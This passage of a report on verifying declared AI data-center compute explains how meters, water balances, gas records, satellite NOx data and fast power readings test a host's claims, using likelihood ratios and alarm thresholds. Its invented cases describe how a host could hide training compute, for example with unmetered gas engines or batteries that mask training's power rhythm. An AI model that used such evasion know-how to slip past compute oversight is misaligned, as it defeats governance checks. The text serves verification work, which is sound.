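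Dates at Abilene are uncertain for similar reasons. Epoch AI had estimated that four buildings, with 0.6 GW of facility power, were operating by spring 2026. It cut that figure to 0.3 GW after Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW was operating. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in an image from March 24. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they started operating around May 23, allowing a month after Oracle's post. The November 1 date for the last two buildings is extrapolated from the pace of earlier construction.

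SynMax's thermal images are separate evidence that the first two buildings were running. They show warm cooling equipment at both buildings and exhaust from one of the ten gas generators, but they don't show whether the 103 MW figure is correct.

### When estimates share a source

If the errors in Epoch AI's IT power estimates follow a bell curve in percentage terms, the factor of 1.4 that covers 80 percent of them corresponds to a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of about 26 percent. Averaging several such estimates reduces the error, but by how much depends on whether they tend to be wrong together. For n estimates with the same standard deviation σ, and a correlation ρ between each pair:

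variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] ÷ n

The standard deviation of the average is the square root of this. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they are identical.

| Number of estimates | Error of the average if ρ = 0 | Error of the average if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |
| 6 | 11% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 18% |

A hundred estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between them are only about as good as two independent ones. A checker would learn more from one new kind of evidence than from more estimates based on the same press release.

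The Abilene estimates are also close enough to suggest that some of them share inputs. If six independent estimates each had a typical error of 26 percent, the highest would usually be almost twice the lowest. At Abilene it is only 1.37 times the lowest. Either some of the methods are more precise than the cooling model or several estimates share inputs, and probably both.

A handful of estimates of one building is too few to calculate ρ, the correlation between their errors. A checker can still ask, for each pair of estimates, what single mistake would make both wrong. Any estimate that depends on the host's own figures should get no weight in a test of the host's report.

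### Likelihood ratios

Evidence can agree with a report and still be useless, because it might agree equally well with a lie. The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates the two:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the report is false ÷ probability of the evidence if it is true

A ratio of 1 means the evidence fits both accounts equally well. A checker updates the odds by multiplying them by the ratio. If the odds that a host is lying are 1 to 99, evidence with a ratio of 50 raises them to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34 percent.

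The next three reports about the example site are invented, as are any probabilities without a named source. Each report starts from odds of 1 to 99.

### The meter shows more power than the host reports

The host reports an average IT load of 50 MW. At the site's PUE of 1.2, the utility meter should read 60 MW, but it reads 96 MW. The 36 MW difference is about 80 times the meter's likely error, so meter error almost certainly doesn't explain it. Hidden computing would explain the reading if the IT load were actually 80 MW, but the extra power might also go to inefficient cooling, another company's equipment or tests of a new hall.

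Suppose 1 in 50 truthful hosts would have an innocent difference this large. Suppose also that 9 in 10 hosts hiding this much computing would draw the extra power through the meter, while the rest would generate it themselves. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45, which raises the probability of a false report to 31 percent. A more accurate meter would hardly change this, because the uncertainty is about where the electricity went.

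If the host attributes its extra power use to cooling, most other outside evidence won't show whether the chips are using that power instead. The site releases 96 MW of heat in either case, so its water use and warm air are consistent with both explanations. Its fans also run in both cases, and its 69,000 chips could draw either 50 or 80 MW.

Cold weather could help test the host's account, in which cooling and losses take 46 MW, because much of that load should disappear on a cold night. If the computers actually draw 80 MW, only 16 MW goes to cooling and losses, so the load can't fall as far. Suppose the load drops by less than 8 MW on cold nights, and that such a small drop has a probability of 80 percent with hidden computing and 10 percent with inefficient cooling. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and if inefficient cooling is the only innocent explanation left, the probability of a false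 report rises to 78 percent. This test wouldn't help if the host said that another company had used the power. A heat meter on the pipes from the host's own computer halls would test either explanation.

### The meter agrees, but water and gas do not

In this case the host reports 55,000 MWh for the month and no on-site generation, and the utility meter also shows 55,000 MWh. But the host has generated another 13,000 MWh with gas engines, as in the earlier example. The meter doesn't measure that electricity, so its reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. A photograph of the engines wouldn't help much either, because many honest hosts keep engines for backup.

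The site's water balance, corrected for the weather, implies 68,000 MWh of heat. If this method has a typical error of 8 percent, and its result is exactly what the false account predicts, the ratio is:

likelihood ratio = e^(½ × (ln(68,000 ÷ 55,000) ÷ 0.08)²) ≈ 34

The result depends heavily on the assumed error. If it were 15 percent, the ratio would be only 2.7.

The gas supplier's records show 117,000 million BTU delivered that month. If 1 in 50 truthful hosts would have another use for that much gas, this evidence has a ratio of 50. If the innocent explanations are unrelated, the two ratios multiply to 1,700, and the probability that the report is false is about 94 percent.

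The two discrepancies may have the same cause, however. Another company might run its own servers on the site, power them with the gas engines and share the host's cooling towers. The host's report about its own computers would then be true. Even if this were the case for only 1 in 200 truthful hosts, it would produce both discrepancies more often than the two common separate causes would by occurring together. The combined ratio would fall from 1,700 to about 180, and the probability to 64 percent.

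Power-plant pollution provides another check, at least at very large sites. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used NASA's TEMPO satellite to measure emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. They estimated that the plant emitted an average of 870 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour after February 2026, about 19 times the 47 kg per hour they calculated from its permit for 41 turbines with pollution controls. Their method would not have detected emissions of 47 kg per hour.

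Gauld and colleagues also had to rule out other causes. A neighboring power plant emitted only about 20 kg per hour, and slightly weaker winds couldn't explain the increase. They also corrected the satellite estimates, because the method gave values too low by a factor of 1.78 at seven plants with their own emissions monitors.

The excess doesn't prove that anyone concealed the turbines. State records list 69 at the plant, mostly temporary units without the pollution controls that the permit required for the permanent ones. The excess also doesn't measure electricity directly, because the controls can remove most of the pollution without changing the electrical output. At the emission rate that Gauld and colleagues inferred for uncontrolled turbines, about 0.93 grams per kWh, an 18 MW source would emit 17 kg per hour. TEMPO would not detect the dishonest host's engines if they emitted at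 about that rate.

### The energy is right, but the work is not

A host could report its energy use accurately but claim that its chips served users all month when they actually trained a new model. The utility meter, water balance, gas records and satellite images would confirm the energy use, but each has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for serving versus training. Chip deliveries don't help either, since the same H100s can do both kinds of work.

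Fast power readings could distinguish between the accounts. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found a 96 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At those rates, an alarm in a five-minute window has a likelihood ratio of 96, and no alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1/25.

Those ratios don't account for innocent work with a similar rhythm. If a tenth of truthful hosts run large batches of stored questions, and the method flags this work 97 percent of the time, the probability of an alarm at a truthful site rises from 1 percent to nearly 11 percent, and the ratio falls from 96 to about 9.

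Watching all day wouldn't help much against this problem, because a batch job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. The checker therefore can't multiply the ratio by itself for every window. Kimpson and colleagues similarly warn that their running total assumes independent false alarms, while a background job at a real site could last for weeks. They recommend setting the threshold from readings taken at the site when no training is running.

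Batteries weaken the evidence further. If half of the hosts that train use them to smooth their power enough to hide the rhythm, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. The absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, so it barely supports the host's report.

A better test would examine the work itself. In one of the verification layers Baker and colleagues propose, trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work to check whether it gives the claimed results. Sensors such as power meters then help check whether the host has declared all the computing at the site.

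### Comparing changes over time

A host can make two monthly totals agree by changing one number in each record. Making separate records rise and fall together is much harder, because each false change must have the right size and timing.

Suppose the meter and the cooling-water records each show 20 sharp changes in a 30-day month, which has 2,880 intervals of 15 minutes. If the records were unrelated, a given change in the meter reading would have about a 2 percent chance of falling within one interval of a change in the water record. The chance that five chosen changes would all match is about 4 in a billion. If the records match, they almost certainly reflect the same activity or have a common cause, such as a heat wave.

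Comparing changes also removes steady errors, such as those from heat that always bypasses the cooling towers. The checker should allow for delays, because tanks and pipes can spread a sudden change in heat over minutes or hours.

Matching changes in water and power records don't show what the computers were doing. The records would still match if the host had reported training as inference. But comparing them would expose a host that claimed a five-day shutdown and falsified only its electricity records.

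Satellite images are usually too infrequent for these comparisons. Epoch AI's record of Abilene contains five high-resolution images, and the March and July 2026 images are about four months apart. The estimated start of Buildings 3 and 4 falls in that gap. A five-day pause would probably fall between images in this record, though one might happen to be taken during it.

TEMPO observes the US every hour, but Gauld and colleagues had to average two weeks of observations to distinguish the plant's plume from the background. The averages still showed emissions rising, from about 530 kg per hour when the plume was first detected in December 2025 to about 1,250 kg per hour by August 2026. Emissions seemed to lag behind the number of installed turbines, which suggests that some stood idle at first. A checker who assumed that every turbine ran from the day it arrived would have overestimated how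 much electricity they generated.

Contractors can sometimes supply more exact dates. Mortenson energized the first transformer of Abilene's larger substation on December 19, 2025, and the whole substation by March 10, 2026. A claim that the substation powered a building in November 2025 would be false, although the building could have run on other power.

### Oak Ridge's sensors around a research reactor

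Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested how well several sensors together can measure heat output. They used the High Flux Isotope Reactor, which produces 85 MW of heat, not far below the example data center's 120 MW. Its cooling system has four pumps and four fan-driven towers and releases the heat outdoors.

In *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements*, Rao, Greulich and colleagues tried to estimate a reactor's power from three kinds of sensors. Infrared cameras recorded the temperature of the pipes and the activity of the pumps and fans. Three infrasound sensors picked up the fans' low-frequency sound, and clamps around power lines measured the current to two of the fans.

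The reactor normally runs at full power for about 20 days, so ordinary records contain few examples of intermediate levels. In a test lasting several hours in November 2018, the operators raised it to 10 percent power three times, then increased it to full power in steps. The researchers used these known levels to train their software on how the signals related to power.

| Signal | Typical error, as a share of full power |
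|---|---|
| Temperature difference between outgoing and returning pipes | 5.1% |
| Activity of all four fans, from infrared | 8.8% |
| Sound of the fans | 12.2% |
| Current for two fans | 16.5% |
| Activity of the pumps, from infrared | 29.6% |
| All signals combined | 3.5% |

Combining the signals worked, but most of the accuracy came from the pipe temperatures. The pump and fan signals helped because heat output depends on both the temperature difference and the water flow, and they give clues to the flow, which the pipe temperatures don't measure. Each of the six Abilene estimates measured little that the others didn't.

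The choice of software mattered too. The 3.5 percent figure combines several statistical methods, and one method had an error of 43 percent on the same data.

An error of 3.5 percent at the example site would be about 4 MW, far less than the 18 MW that the dishonest host is hiding. But Rao and colleagues trained and tested their software on different parts of a single day's data. The error could be much larger in July than on the November day of the test. A presentation from the US government's Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D treats the effect of weather as a separate research problem, because weather changes how signals near the tower relate to the reactor's power.

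A related Oak Ridge project, *Predicting The Power Level Of A Nuclear Reactor*, added seismic, radiation and ventilation readings. It found that naïve Bayes, a simple statistical method that tolerates missing data, predicted the power level better than a more complex method. Tolerating missing data would also be useful at a data center, where sensors fail and clouds block satellites, though a data center has no equivalent of the radiation readings.

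The physics of pumps, fans and cooling towers also applies to data centers. But the Oak Ridge sensors, though outside the cooling system, were on the reactor's site and close enough to monitor individual pipes. A checker would need similar access, plus a period of known power levels for calibration. The host could provide that period by stepping its load up and down while the checker's own meter recorded the power draw. If the checker relied on the host's meter, any false readings would become part of the calibration.

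### Setting an alarm threshold

A checker has to decide how large a discrepancy must be before it acts. For the water balance with its 8 percent error, the choice works out like this:

| False-alarm rate per month | Water estimate must exceed the report by | False alarms a year at 10 truthful sites | Chance of catching the dishonest host in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6 | 84% |
| 1% | 20% | About 1 | 63% |
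| 0.1% | 28% | About 1 every 8 years | 33% |

Averaging three months of data at the 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise the chance of detection from 63 to 99 percent if the monthly errors were independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would rise only to 82 percent. The lower figure is more realistic because a wrong assumption about the cooling towers lasts from month to month.

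Running more tests creates more false alarms. Five independent tests a month, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would give a truthful host a 45 percent chance of at least one alarm in a year. The checker should therefore limit the combined false-alarm rate of all the tests before seeing the data, so that it can't keep trying new comparisons until one looks suspicious.

For continuous monitoring, a checker can also require an anomaly to last before raising an alarm. Kimpson's current probe starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, and ends it after five normal ones. He reports both the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm, because a single false alarm that lasts all day would barely raise the hourly count.

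The right threshold also depends on what the alarm will trigger. If both errors have known costs, a checker should act when:

likelihood ratio > odds that the host is truthful × cost of acting wrongly ÷ cost of missing a violation

If the odds are 99 to 1 against a violation, and missing one is 20 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the checker should ask the host for an explanation once the likelihood ratio reaches about 5. If an unnecessary inspection is as bad as a missed violation, the checker should inspect once the ratio reaches 99. In the gas-engine example, the water balance alone gives a ratio of 34, which would justify a question. Adding the gas records raises the ratio to 180, which would justify an inspection.

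### What to do about a discrepancy

If a record disagrees with the host's report, the checker should first look for its own mistakes, such as a wrong transformer ratio or two records that cover different dates. If the discrepancy remains, the checker can ask the host for an explanation without revealing which record disagreed. A host that knew the water figures were the problem could invent a leak to fit them.

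A good explanation also has other consequences that the checker can verify. If the host says engineers were testing a new hall with electric heaters, there should be a rental invoice for the heaters, and the load should fall when the test ends. The checker should then look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. In the gas-engine case, a thermal drone flight for about $1,000 would be more useful than another month of grid readings because it could show whether the engines were running.

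If that doesn't settle the matter, an agreement could provide for an inspection or a temporary meter. The host might refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a checker could then presume a violation, as in nuclear verification, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second option seems fairer because the checker doesn't have to guess the host's motive.

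When inspectors can't resolve a case, the last resort Koopmanschap and Barten describe, taken from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is to switch the hardware off and keep verifying that it stays off. Outside evidence is well suited to that task because a checker doesn't have to distinguish 55,000 MWh from 68,000 MWh when either amount would be a violation.
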